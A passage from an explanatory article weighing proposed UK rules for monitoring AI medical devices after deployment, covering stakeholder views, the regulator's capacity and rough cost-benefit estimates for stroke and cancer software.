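A survey of 2,214 UK adults that the Health Foundation analysed is a better guide to public opinion. It used a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses, and found in December 2025 that people put patient safety, accountability and explainability ahead of innovation, speed and economic benefit in regulation. This broadly supports the patients' answers, but it does not show that 77% of the public think the current rules are too loose, and most people probably do not know what the rules are.

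### Support and doubts

The patient safety argument for the reforms is that, under the existing system, patients discover faults by being harmed. It also holds that hospitals should not have to prove a product is unsafe, because the manufacturer profits from the product and knows most about it. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients want "clear accountability if things go wrong", though as the Commission's deputy chair she was also defending her own proposals.

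Industry's best argument is that excessive caution also harms patients, though less visibly. If a reporting duty costs so much that a small company withdraws useful stroke software, the harm to patients whose blockages it would have found goes unreported. It is also unfair to hold companies responsible for results that hospitals refuse to share. After the June findings, techUK wrote that industry's priorities were "well represented in the evidence". The trade body ABHI welcomed the Commission's final recommendations but stressed that regulation should be proportionate and predictable.

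Radiologists have a practical reason to support monitoring. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that getting it right "will give doctors confidence to use AI tools". For example, if doctors know that a product missed 8% of blockages last quarter at hospitals like their own, they can decide how much to rely on it, instead of having to either trust an old study or check everything.

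Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, called the emphasis on continuous monitoring "exactly right" and said that, in his company's experience, performance can change in routine use. Newton's Tree sells monitoring to the NHS, so it would gain from a requirement to monitor. His remark and Harden's both come from the government's press release, which collected supportive quotes and is unlikely to include objections.

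The most serious doubts are about capacity. In February and March 2026, the MHRA held discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations. The participants, who would have to do much of the monitoring, described difficulty in tracking performance over time, a limited ability to record near misses and too few resources for continuous oversight. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation raised a similar concern about NHS capacity, although her organisation supported the Commission's research.

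ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, makes a related point: regulation can set requirements, but the way staff use AI on wards also depends on local knowledge and technical capability. A law cannot give a hospital an analyst who knows how to investigate a rise in the miss rate. If hospitals receive the duty without the staff, they may fill in the forms and learn very little from them.

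Supporters can reply that hospitals already bear the risk of using these tools, whether or not they have the staff to measure it, and that a hospital that cannot find out whether its stroke software works should perhaps not be using it. That is a good reason to delay a purchase, but a weaker reason to stop using a tool that the hospital already depends on and that probably does more good than harm.

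### Could the MHRA cope?

Few figures have been published on what the new monitoring would require, so this calculation is rough. Suppose 500 AI devices are on the British market and the MHRA receives one performance report a year for each. If an assessor spends two days on each report, reading them all would take 1,000 working days a year, the work of four to five full-time staff.

Responding to alarms would add to the workload. Those 500 devices amount to 10,000 installations. If hospitals checked each installation's results twice a year and treated anything as unusual as the stroke example as an alarm, chance alone would produce about 500 alarms a year. Handling them at five days each would take another 11 or so staff.

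A national regulator might be able to employ about 16 specialists, but they would need to understand both medicine and statistics, and technology companies could offer them higher salaries. The calculation also assumes that nothing is wrong with any device. The MHRA would therefore need manufacturers to investigate most alarms first and send on those they could not explain. It would also need to make enough spot checks to discourage manufacturers from dismissing alarms too readily.

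Government funding for AI Airlock covers experiments with monitoring, not routine monitoring across the country. Higher manufacturer fees could pay for the MHRA's share of routine monitoring. A flat fee would be hard on small companies, so it would make sense to base fees on a device's risk and the number of patients it is used on.

### Is it worth the cost?

A hospital should be able to check the stroke software fairly cheaply. If a member of staff paid £30 an hour takes two minutes to compare each of the 1,000 results with the specialist's report, that costs about £1,000 a year. The results and reports will differ on roughly 100 scans, mostly because of false alarms, and a radiologist who spends ten minutes on each at £100 an hour adds about £1,700. The total is about £2,700 a year, excluding the cost of setting up the system.

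The cancer software would cost more to monitor because hospitals cannot wait for missed cancers to become apparent. Rereading the sample of 890 cleared scans from the earlier example, at five minutes each, would cost about £7,400 in radiologists' time. Britain is also short of radiologists, so the rereading would delay other patients' scans.

The benefit a hospital gets for its £2,700 depends on how often such software fails. Suppose a failure causes ten extra misses a year and specialists catch half of them in time, leaving five patients a year with late treatment or none. If monitoring gets the fault corrected after one year instead of two, it spares five patients.

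| Share of tools that develop such a fault each year | Cost of monitoring per fault found | Cost per patient spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | £54,000 | About £11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | £270,000 | £54,000 |
| 1 in 500 | £1.35 million | £270,000 |

At the top of the table, monitoring looks like very good value because a severe stroke can leave somebody needing lifelong care. At the bottom, the NHS could probably help more people by spending the money on something else. Existing studies of drift do not show which row is closest to the truth. Finding out would be one useful result of the first few years of monitoring.

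The calculation leaves out some benefits. Pooled results could reveal a fault sooner, and a manufacturer that expects regular checks may test its updates more carefully. It also leaves out the effects of false alarms, including the harm to patients if a hospital switches off software that was working. The speed of the correction matters as much as either of these. If the hospital and the manufacturer argue for a year after finding the fault, the monitoring the hospital paid for prevents no harm during that time.

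The fifth claim is therefore much more convincing for some devices than for others. It is strong for stroke software because a miss can be disastrous and the correct answer is soon known. Software that outlines organs for radiotherapy needs a different approach. A specialist already corrects its outlines by hand, so the hospital could learn a good deal with very little extra work by counting the corrections.
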